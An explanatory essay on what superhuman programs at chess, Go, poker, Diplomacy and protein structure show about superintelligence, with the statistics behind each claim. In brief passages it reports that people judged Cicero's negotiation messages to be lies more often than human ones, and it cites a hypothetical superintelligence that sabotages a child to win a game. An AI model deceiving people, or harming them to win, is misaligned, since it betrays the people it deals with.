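# What superhuman programs in chess, Go, poker, Diplomacy and protein folding show about being better than people at a task

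## The claim under test and the five cases

Computer programs have overtaken the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Another program plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation, better than most human players. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins with an accuracy that only laboratory experiments used to reach. Calculators passed people at arithmetic long before, and few people found that alarming. These five tasks drew more attention because people had thought they required judgement.

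Researchers now cite the five cases in a dispute about superintelligence, roughly an AI system that outthinks people at nearly everything. Some take them as evidence that machines need not stop at the human level. Others reply that games are unusual tasks, and that a machine's lead in one of them is a poor guide to how well machines would do at other things.

### The argument against games as a guide

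The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most direct version of the sceptical reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by Knight Columbia, a free-speech institute at Columbia University. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as a separate species. One passage is headed "Games provide misleading intuitions about the possibility of superintelligence".

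Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, "the ability to modify one's environment", because they think it is what matters for AI's effects. Intelligence, they say, has no clear definition in comparisons across species, and nobody can measure it on a single scale. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but enormously more power, because of their knowledge and tools. Capability, meaning what a system can do when someone tests it, is separate from power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably go on rising indefinitely, but they think people can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt this and concentrate on giving the systems the right aims.

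Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI's help, since people absorb tools into what they do. Chess looks like a counterexample, because a grandmaster using an engine (a program that plays a board game and evaluates its positions) can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the limits of human abilities, above all speed, and argue that few real tasks reward fast sequential calculation as chess does. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole. Whether speed explains the machines' lead is open to question, and the way these programs train offers some evidence.

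Finally, they predict that AI can far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others, they think, people already perform close to the limit set by chance. They name two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they expect AI to have no meaningful advantage over trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, and persuading people to act against their own interests. The qualification about self-interest matters to them because one well-known set of persuasion tests only asked participants whether they believed a claim, or at most put a £20 bonus at stake. They doubt that such tests show much about talking a person into something dangerous. A critical essay, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that both predictions are already failing and uses the history of chess to suggest how the whole argument may hold up over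 time.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sorted the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). He argued that "most tasks aren't like chess". On this scheme, faster thinking helps a great deal in chess but rather little in medicine, presumably because progress in medicine depends on facts that nobody has discovered yet.

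### Irreducible error

Much of this rests on the idea of irreducible error, which is error that no predictor can remove because the outcome is partly random. A child and a supercomputer will each call about half of a thousand fair coin tosses correctly. If the coin is bent so that it lands heads 70% of the time, skill helps, but only up to a point. Someone who calls heads at random 70% of the time will be right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Someone who always calls heads will be right about 70% of the time, and no predictor can do better over a long run.

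A task's headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible one. The bent coin has no headroom once one person notices the bend. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so chance doesn't limit performance, and the headroom is how far people fall short of perfect play, which turned out to be a long way. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that geopolitical forecasting is much more like the coin than like chess.

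The idea is sound, but it is harder to apply than the coin example suggests. How random an outcome is depends on what the predictor can observe, so a good enough camera trained on the coin in mid-air would beat 70%. We also know the coin's limit because we stipulated it, but nobody knows the limit for elections. We therefore can't check directly how close the best forecasters have come to it, and the practical test is whether something does better.

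Barak and Edelman make a related argument about long-range strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Events are harder to predict the further off they are, and past some point, they argue, a sophisticated planner does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb. Extra skill therefore helps mostly in work that someone can judge on its own merits soon after it is done, such as a piece of software or a bridge design, and much less in running a company or a country.

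### What the other side means by superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He never counted a chess program as an instance of it. He also ruled out companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. The scientific community can't hold a conversation, for example. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the term familiar, uses similar wording. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a passage from the book that groups chess programs with calculators and with bats, which interpret sonar better than people. Bostrom thinks the profound issues arise only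 with machines general enough to stand in for people across the board.

A widely used classification, "Levels of AGI", draws the same line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set it out in *Position* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The classification rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Its performance levels include, in ascending order, "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill), "Expert" (the 90th), "Exceptional" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (outperforming 100% of humans). It rates three systems as superhuman but narrow: AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its label for general systems at that level is "Artificial Superintelligence", marked "not yet achieved"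 in 2023.

Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate. They put Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, one row below superhuman, as exceptional, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it as an early case of superhuman performance. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think generality should not be split into just narrow and general, and propose five levels instead.

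Nobody on this side thinks a chess engine is a superintelligence, but games are part of the case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses chess, Go, shogi and AlphaFold to show that machines have passed people at several tasks, then adds that AI development is moving towards more general systems. Together, these observations suggest a system that is both general and better than people. This inference assumes that what happened within each narrow task can happen across many tasks at once, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

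Their opening claim, that intelligence has no single scale, is a separate one, and the evidence from games hardly bears on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel largely agree with it. They expect AI to combine superhuman feats with errors that few people would make, and they think any single score for general intelligence would be arbitrary. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replies by borrowing a 2017 spoof that "proves" by the same reasoning that no machine can be larger than a person. Size does raise real puzzles, such as whether a long thin snake is bigger than a man or whether a hot air balloon has negative size, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. This seems a fair answer to the claim that the word is meaningless, but it doesn't affect the prediction about headroom.

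### Three things people mean by "superhuman"

The two sides also misunderstand each other because "superhuman" can mean better than the best unaided person, better than people using whatever tools they like, or able to gain power outside the task.

Morris and colleagues mostly have in mind a comparison with unaided people, which is also what a match between a program and a champion measures. Task superiority here means reliably scoring higher than the best people at one defined task, and it implies nothing about any other task. *Superintelligent*, a reference entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, makes finer distinctions. A "strongly superhuman" program beats everybody by a significant margin, a "weakly superhuman" one beats everybody most of the time, and an "optimal" one plays so well that improvement is impossible.

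Comparing a program with people who have tools sets a harder standard, which is often the relevant one outside games. Barak and Edelman stress that chess is unusual in barring the human player from using tools. In any real contest, people would use code-writing programs, protein predictors and other tools, so an ambitious AI should be measured against a human organisation well supplied with AI. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a human baseline should include tools and suggest that it may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they say, the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher standard in another way, by requiring a superintelligence to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It names AlphaFold and AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, as systems that don't qualify.

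Yudkowsky's entry illustrates the remaining sense with noughts and crosses. Any careful player can force a draw, so a superintelligence could not beat a competent child within the rules. In the real world, if it badly wanted to win, it might sabotage the child. That requires the ability to act outside the game, which a chess engine lacks however strong it becomes. A sceptical forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), argues that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". It would bet life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before the rest of humanity, playing together, won one. Yet AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, mostly arrived at openings that people had played for hundreds of years and found no shortcut to victory.

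Both camps can slide from superiority at a task to power. Anyone who goes straight from AlphaZero's results to machines overpowering humanity skips the steps in between. Narayanan and Kapoor also move too quickly when they say that people with AI will match AI and conclude that control becomes much more tractable. A grandmaster who relays an engine's moves adds nothing to the strength of the play, and matches the engine only because it has no aims beyond the position. If a system had aims of its own, pairing it with a person would not offer the same reassurance about control. Chess cannot settle whether such systems will exist.

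### The five tasks

In chess, two players take turns on a board that both can see in full. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the opponent's king so that it cannot escape, and many games end in a draw. Chess involves no luck, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

Go is the same kind of game. Two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board at the end. Go has far more possible positions than chess.

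Players of both games measure strength by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. A win counts 1 and a draw ½. If one player's rating is higher by d points, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of ½. For a lead of 800 points the exponent is −2, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The weaker player would then average about one point in a hundred games, from one win or two draws, for example. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives ratings of about 1000 for a beginner, 1800 for a strong club player, 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the highest any person has reached, and more than 3600 for the best engines. Carlsen's peak is over 700 points below the engines, nearly as large a gap as the one between the beginner and the club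 player, and the formula gives him less than two points in a hundred games. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

Poker players have hidden information. In Texas hold'em, the version that most AI research uses, each player has two private cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards. Players bet that they have the best hand, or bluff to make the others fold. Because chance decides so many single hands, success means winning chips on average over thousands of them. The rules forbid players to cooperate.

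Diplomacy depends on cooperation. Seven players, each controlling a European power from the years before the First World War, negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from a second unit. That unit often belongs to a neighbour, who is free to break a promise to help. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map. Otherwise the survivors share a draw, or tournament organisers award points for centres held.

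Protein structure prediction has no opponent. The predictor receives the sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make up the protein's chain, and must work out how the chain folds in three dimensions. In CASP, an exercise held every two years, research groups predict the structures of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and assessors score each prediction by how closely it matches the experimental result. The groups use their own software, so in this case the humans have had tools from the start.

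## How superiority was measured: matches and blind tests

How well a match shows that a program is better than the best people depends on whom it played and for how long. The best-known results in chess and Go come from a handful of games against one champion, but stronger evidence came later from programs playing each other. Poker researchers needed far more games because the luck of the cards can hide a large difference in skill for tens of thousands of hands. In Diplomacy, seven players share a board, which makes it hard to isolate one player's skill. Protein folding has no opponents, so programs were measured by blind tests instead.

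### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 3.5–2.5 over six games. An earlier version had lost to him 4–2 in February 1996. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the team built the machine. After the 1996 match they redesigned the chess chip, more than doubled the number of chips, and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, which scores positions. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and some of the new ones addressed specific problems the team had noticed in the 1996 games.

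Kasparov had much less information to work with. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch on a University of Alberta site, outsiders knew only that IBM had remade the chip and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on the new machine's chess knowledge since August 1996, though a smaller version had played exhibition games before the match.

The Elo formula, turned round, converts a match score into a rating lead. If s is the share of the points that a player scored, then

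rating lead = 400 × log10(s/(1 − s))

In 1997 Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against the world champion, or 0.583, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points. Six games are far too few to establish a lead that small. If two equal players drew half their games, each would still win a six-game match about 39% of the time. The match showed that a machine could beat the champion, but it is weak evidence that Deep Blue could do so reliably, which task superiority requires. It therefore seems reasonable that Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue one level below superhuman.

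Twenty years later, DeepMind tested AlphaZero against another program instead of a human. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match, played at one minute a move, against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It scored 64% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo. The lead looks modest because strong engines draw so often, which compresses the differences between their ratings. If each of the 28 decisive games had been a coin toss, AlphaZero's chance of winning all of them would have been about 1 in 268 million.

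Silver and colleagues also ran 100-game matches from each of the twelve most popular human openings, and AlphaZero came out ahead from all twelve, so its lead didn't depend on steering the game into unfamiliar positions. But DeepMind chose the conditions. Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, and the fixed minute per move stopped it from saving time for difficult ones. The exact margin therefore deserves some caution, though it hardly matters for the comparison with people, since engines were already far stronger than any human player.

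### Go

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. More than 200 million people watched, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, highlights move 37 of the second game, which professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo.

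Statistically, AlphaGo's five games against Lee are little better evidence of superiority than Deep Blue's six. These Go matches had no draws, so a player facing an equal opponent would win 4–1 or 5–0 in 6 cases out of 32, or 19% of the time. A long run of much stronger programs settled the matter. AlphaGo had started by learning from games between human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random play and learned only by self-play (playing against copies of itself). DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

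The rating formula divides by zero when the score is 100%, but 100 straight wins still give a lower limit on the lead. A player who wins 97% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of winning 100 games in a row, and a 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. So AlphaGo Zero was probably at least 600 points stronger than the program that beat Lee 4–1. AlphaZero then beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 points, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, describes as slight. The AlphaGo Zero in that match had trained for only three days, and DeepMind went on to train it for much longer, so AlphaZero was not playing the best version.

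Chaining these results together assumes that a program which beats a stronger player will beat a weaker one by more. This is usually true, but all the programs in the chain came from one laboratory and learned in similar ways, so they could share a weakness that games between them would never expose, a possibility that turned out to matter in Go.

### Poker: taking the luck out

Researchers measure poker winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or milli-big-blinds (mbb). In Texas hold'em, the big blind is the larger of two forced bets posted before each hand, and the small blind is half its size. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives two reference points for two-player games. Professionals consider 50 mbb a hand a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb a hand, because they alternate between losing the big blind (1,000) and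 the small blind (500).

A single hand can swing by many thousands of mbb, so luck obscures such margins. In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, an earlier program, by 91 mbb a hand. Moravčík and colleagues cite that match as evidence that even 80,000 hands may be too few to separate players of clearly different skill.

They dealt with this by using a method called AIVAT, which subtracts an estimate of the luck from each result. Every time a card falls, the method estimates how much the hand is now worth to a player and compares this with the average over all the cards that could have fallen:

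adjusted result = chips won − sum of (value after the card that fell − average value over all possible cards)

If a hand is worth two big blinds on average and the next card raises its value to ten, the method subtracts eight from the final result. These corrections average zero over all possible deals, so they can't favour either side in the long run. If the estimates of value are poor, the corrections just remove less of the noise. AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices, since the researchers know the probability that it will bluff or fold.

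In the researchers' match, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT reduced that number by a factor of about 44. A match of 3,000 hands gave a result about as precise as 130,000 hands would have given without it.

Researchers in Canada and the Czech Republic used this method to test their program DeepStack in November and December 2016. The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 self-described professionals from 17 countries. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em (a version with no cap on bet size) within four weeks, and offered the best three prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. DeepStack won an average of 492 mbb a hand across 44,852 hands. After the correction for luck, the average was 486, more than twenty standard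 deviations from zero.

The choice of opponents accounts for some of DeepStack's very large margin. Only 11 players finished their 3,000 hands. DeepStack won 394 mbb a hand against those 11, and it beat ten of them by a statistically significant amount. The best of them lost 70 mbb a hand, which was within the range of chance. The 22 who stopped early must have lost about 740 mbb a hand on average, nearly what they would have lost by folding every time. Some had probably stopped trying, or never tried hard, because only three people could win any money. DeepStack was clearly better than the professionals who took part, but it is less certain that it was better than the best specialists.

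Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, faced a harder test in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a contest of 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top professionals who specialised in the two-player game, for a $200,000 prize pool. Brown and Sandholm chose two-player poker partly because it produces a clear winner, whereas at a bigger table players can collude, or one bad player can make a mediocre one look good. According to Carnegie Mellon, Libratus beat each of the four individually and won by 147 mbb a hand overall. That is $14.70 a hand with a big blind of $100, or nearly $1.8 million in chips over the match. The developers put the statistical significance at 99.98%.

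Although 147 is much smaller than 486, the evidence of task superiority is stronger for Libratus, because its opponents were specialists with real money at stake, each played many more hands against it, and they had weeks to look for weaknesses. Libratus also improved during the match, using a module that identified where the opponents' bets fell outside its prepared strategy and computed new responses for those parts of the game.

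Pluribus, developed by Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, plays six-player poker, the format people usually play. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that it is stronger than top professionals in that format. In the main experiment, 13 professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, played five at a time against one copy of Pluribus for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that Pluribus won by 48 mbb a hand, again after correction for luck. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus in a second experiment. The copies won by 32 mbb a hand overall, and by 25 against Ferguson.

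Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus won at a lower rate than Libratus or DeepStack. This is partly because Pluribus played at a six-player table. Each player there posts the blinds only once every six hands, so a player who always folds loses 250 mbb a hand, a third of the two-player figure, and there is less to win from each opponent. Pluribus's margin of 48 mbb a hand is therefore more impressive than it looks next to Libratus's 147. However, Pluribus's sample is much smaller, and equilibrium theory gives weaker guarantees for six players than for two.

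### Diplomacy: playing well with people

In 2022 researchers at Meta published Cicero, a program that plays full Diplomacy, including the private negotiation in English. It played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the average of the human players, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Some people still did better, and the league was not a gathering of the world's best players, although the press and even the journal that published the work spoke of mastery.

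Researchers took a different approach to Diplomacy from the one that worked in chess. In a two-player game with a winner and a loser, a program trained by self-play can aim at a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In Diplomacy, a program needs partners, who have habits of their own. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example that a program that learned to communicate by talking only to copies of itself would almost certainly not arrive at English. In the same way, a program can learn moves that don't work with other players. DORA, an earlier program from the same group, learned Diplomacy by self-play with no human games. It became superhuman at a two-player version and played well with copies of itself on the full-sized board, but it did badly with anyone else.

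Their remedy was to charge the program a price for straying from human habits. They first trained a model to imitate human players, so that for any position it gives the probability of each move a person might choose. The program then maximises

expected score − λ × (distance between its own move probabilities and the human ones)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty for it. Once the calculation settles, each move's probability is proportional to its human probability multiplied by exp(expected score/λ).

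Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B's expected score is 0.1 higher. With λ = 1, the program plays B about 11% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.1 it plays B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it almost always plays B. A high λ makes the program imitate people closely, while a low λ makes it a strong player that still prefers human-looking moves when the difference in value is tiny.

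The resulting program, Diplodocus, plays the variant without messages, in which players signal only through their moves. When planning, it treats the other players as a mixture of types, from those who optimise carefully to those who play by habit, and chooses its own move with a low λ. On the first turn it uses a higher value so that its openings look more like human ones. Cicero used an earlier form of the same method to predict and choose moves, and added a language model, trained on human games, that wrote messages to fit Cicero's planned moves.

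Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament against 62 people recruited through Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. Each game had six people and one program, all anonymous, and the players knew one was a machine. To discourage collusion, the organisers paid players by the hour and gave no prize for results. A player's score in each game was the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so seven equal players would get 14.3% each.

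Two versions of Diplodocus played 50 games each and had average scores of 27% and 26%. A rating model ranked them first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. The person ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games. Another program, DORA, averaged 13%, close to an equal one-seventh share. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

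The tournament's statistical errors are wide, about four percentage points for the programs and more for most of the people, and the contractor running it ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The researchers say the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. They claim it is at least expert level within this group, which seems right.

### Whether Cicero won by talking

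Cicero's league result did not show whether its points came from strategy or negotiation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games. Humans filled 69 places, two to four per game, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which the researchers took as a strong sign of superhuman strategy.

I would discount that somewhat, because Cicero held 59% of the places. If everyone had been equally good, one of its copies would have won about 14 games. Twenty is still well above that, and Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven countries. But the human players had only ten minutes per turn, during which they also had to write down their planned moves and mark every message they sent or received as honest or not. Cicero didn't have to do either, and it sent far more messages.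 The researchers acknowledge that this volume may have overwhelmed inexperienced players.

To test how much talking helped, researchers had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, with an uncertainty range that included zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. The test probably understates how much talking helps among people, since copies of Cicero seldom act on each other's suggestions.

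The Diplomacy games with people gave a more direct measure of persuasion. Before each round of negotiation, players entered the moves they intended to make. A player counted as persuaded if their final orders included a move that someone had suggested and that they had not planned. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, and Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. Software made these judgements from the text of the messages, and a check by hand found that about four in five of the successes it reported were correct.

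People thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Software that looked for broken promises found that Cicero broke its promises to people less often than other people did, but this comparison is unreliable because about half of the broken promises it reported were false alarms. By the end of a game, players could usually tell which of their neighbours were machines.

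Cicero probably won mainly by tactics. It was about half as good as people at changing someone's mind, the skill that attracted researchers to Diplomacy. Programs play the game better than most people, and perhaps better than nearly everyone when the games are fast. But no test has shown one reliably beating the best players, so they do not qualify as superhuman in the strongest sense.

### Protein structures: measuring against the laboratory

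Researchers judged protein structure predictions against laboratory results. There was no human champion to beat, because nobody could work out a protein's shape from its sequence by skill alone.

Groups that enter CASP typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The targets include proteins with no detectable relative among the known structures, and the average target is harder to predict than a structure picked at random from the public database.

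The main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT_TS. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes how assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and compare the positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then average the four percentages. If 70% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 88.75. A badly misplaced loop lowers this score only a little, but it can greatly increase an ordinary average of the errors.

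AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth round of CASP, in 2020. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives its GDT_TS as 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.1, over 96 targets. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) instead reports the typical error in the position of the backbone, the protein's main chain, leaving out the worst-placed 5%. Over 87 protein domains, the separately folded parts of a protein, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best of the 146 entries. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold's typical error was less than the width of an atom.

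*Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* mentions in passing that the program also beat groups in which people helped the software. In that respect the comparison is stricter than a match against an unaided champion.

The claim that AlphaFold matches experiment needs more care, because experiments have errors too. Proteins move, and some laboratory methods report a set of alternative shapes instead of a single one. Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*, used this movement to estimate how uncertain the scores are, since a small difference between two good models may fall within that uncertainty. A prediction can't get measurably better once it differs from the experimental structure by no more than two experiments might differ from each other.

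Later rounds seem to have reached that point for single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues found in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the share of predictions within 1 ångström had not increased over the last three rounds. They think this is consistent with predictions approaching the experimental limit.

Jumper and colleagues claim that AlphaFold's accuracy is competitive with experiment in a majority of cases. They also tested it on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories released after its training data ended. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, which partly reflects mistakes in how the domains fit together, because they scored whole chains.

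### The tests side by side

IBM and DeepMind each challenged a champion, Libratus played invited specialists, and the DeepStack and Diplodocus teams used volunteers. Of these, volunteers are the weakest basis for a claim about the best people, however many take part. None of the tests measured power outside the task, so the last column of the table covers only the other two senses of "superhuman": better than the best unaided people, and better than people with tools.

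| Test | Comparator | Sample | Margin | Sense of "superhuman" it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, chess, 1997 | World champion | 6 games | 3.5–2.5 | Beat the best unaided person once; too few games to show reliability |
| AlphaZero, chess, 2017 | Stockfish, already far above people | 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | Better than the best unaided people, by way of another program |
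| AlphaGo, Go, 2016 | Lee Sedol | 5 games | 4–1 | Beat a top unaided player; too few games to show reliability |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, 2017 | The AlphaGo version that beat Lee | 100 games | 100–0 | Better than the best unaided people, by way of another program |
| DeepStack, two-player poker, 2016 | 33 self-described professionals | 44,852 hands | 486 mbb a hand | Better than the professionals who entered; unclear against the best |
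| Libratus, two-player poker, 2017 | 4 leading specialists | 120,000 hands | 147 mbb a hand | Better than the best unaided people |
| Pluribus, six-player poker, 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 hands | 48 mbb a hand | Better than top unaided people, on a smaller sample |
| Cicero, Diplomacy, 2022 | Players in an online league | 40 games | Over twice the average score; top 10% | Neither; a strong player, below the best |
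| Diplodocus, Diplomacy without messages, 2022 | 62 recruited players, beginner to expert | 50 games for each version | 27% and 26%, against 25% for the top-ranked person | Neither; expert level, with no proven lead over the best |
| AlphaFold 2, protein structure, 2020 | Other CASP groups and laboratory structures | 87 domains | Median error 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best | Better than people with tools; no human champion existed |

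## How far an advantage can grow, and where it comes from

How far a program can surpass people at a task depends on the gap between the best human performance and the best possible one. For a few games, researchers know exactly what the best possible performance is.

### Games with a known value

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta announced in *Checkers is solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989. The group did not have to analyse every position, because proving that a player can always draw requires only one good reply to each move the opponent might make. According to the University of Alberta (2007), the proof required solving 19 of the standard three-move openings, and the group planned to solve the rest.

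Game theorists call the result of perfect play by both sides the value of the game. A perfect player gets at least that result against anyone, and no better against another perfect player. In checkers, a perfect player still beats people who make mistakes, so the statement in IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007) that even perfect play would leave readers "absolutely no chance of winning" is true only against a perfect opponent. How far a program can surpass the best people at checkers therefore depends on how often they make mistakes. Marion Tinsley, the champion, beat Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992. He made so few mistakes that even a perfect program would probably have drawn most of its games with him.

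Chess and Go also have a value, because every finite two-player game with no luck or hidden information has one, but nobody knows what it is. *Truth From Zero?*, a 2017 post on a computer science blog, credited AlphaZero's training method with skill "approaching perfection", but we can't check that directly for full games. The best chess engines are rated more than 700 points above Carlsen's peak, which shows only that there was at least that much room for improvement over people.

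Most strong players believe that chess is a draw. If they are right, ratings become a poor guide to how close an engine is to perfect play. Suppose the stronger of two engines never loses and wins a share w of the games. Then

rating lead = 400 × log10((1 + w)/(1 − w))

AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish gave it a lead of 100 Elo points. With 10 wins and 90 draws the lead would have been 35 points, and with 2 wins and 98 draws it would have been 7. If the best engine makes a losing mistake in one game out of fifty, a perfect program might therefore be rated only a few points above it. Organisers of engine tournaments often start games from lopsided openings, because otherwise the top engines would draw nearly all of them.

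In protein structure prediction, the accuracy of the experiments limits how much improvement the test can measure. A program that described how a protein moves could still be more useful than AlphaFold without scoring much higher when its predictions are compared with one fixed structure.

### Why an equilibrium strategy cannot lose

Poker players hide their cards, so a player who always acts the same way with the same hand reveals information about their cards. The best strategies therefore involve some randomness. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent.

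Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner £1. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with probability one third. If the opponent plays rock, this strategy wins with paper a third of the time, loses with scissors a third of the time and ties otherwise, so it breaks even on average. The same is true against paper or scissors, so even a clever opponent can't expect to win money.

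Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of 25p a round. Game theorists call this 25p the strategy's exploitability. The equilibrium player doesn't win this money, because choosing each move a third of the time still only breaks even against someone who plays too much rock.

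An equilibrium strategy can still win money, because some mistakes lose money against it. If rock, paper, scissors had a fourth move, twig, that lost to the other three, the equilibrium strategy would never play it. At £1 a round, an opponent who played twig one round in ten would lose an average of 10p a round to that strategy. Poker has many such mistakes, such as folding a hand that is worth a call. Programs that aim at equilibrium can therefore win by wide margins without studying their opponents' habits.

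The guarantee holds because the two players' winnings add up to zero. At equilibrium, the opponent can't win more by switching strategy, so switching can't make the program lose more either.

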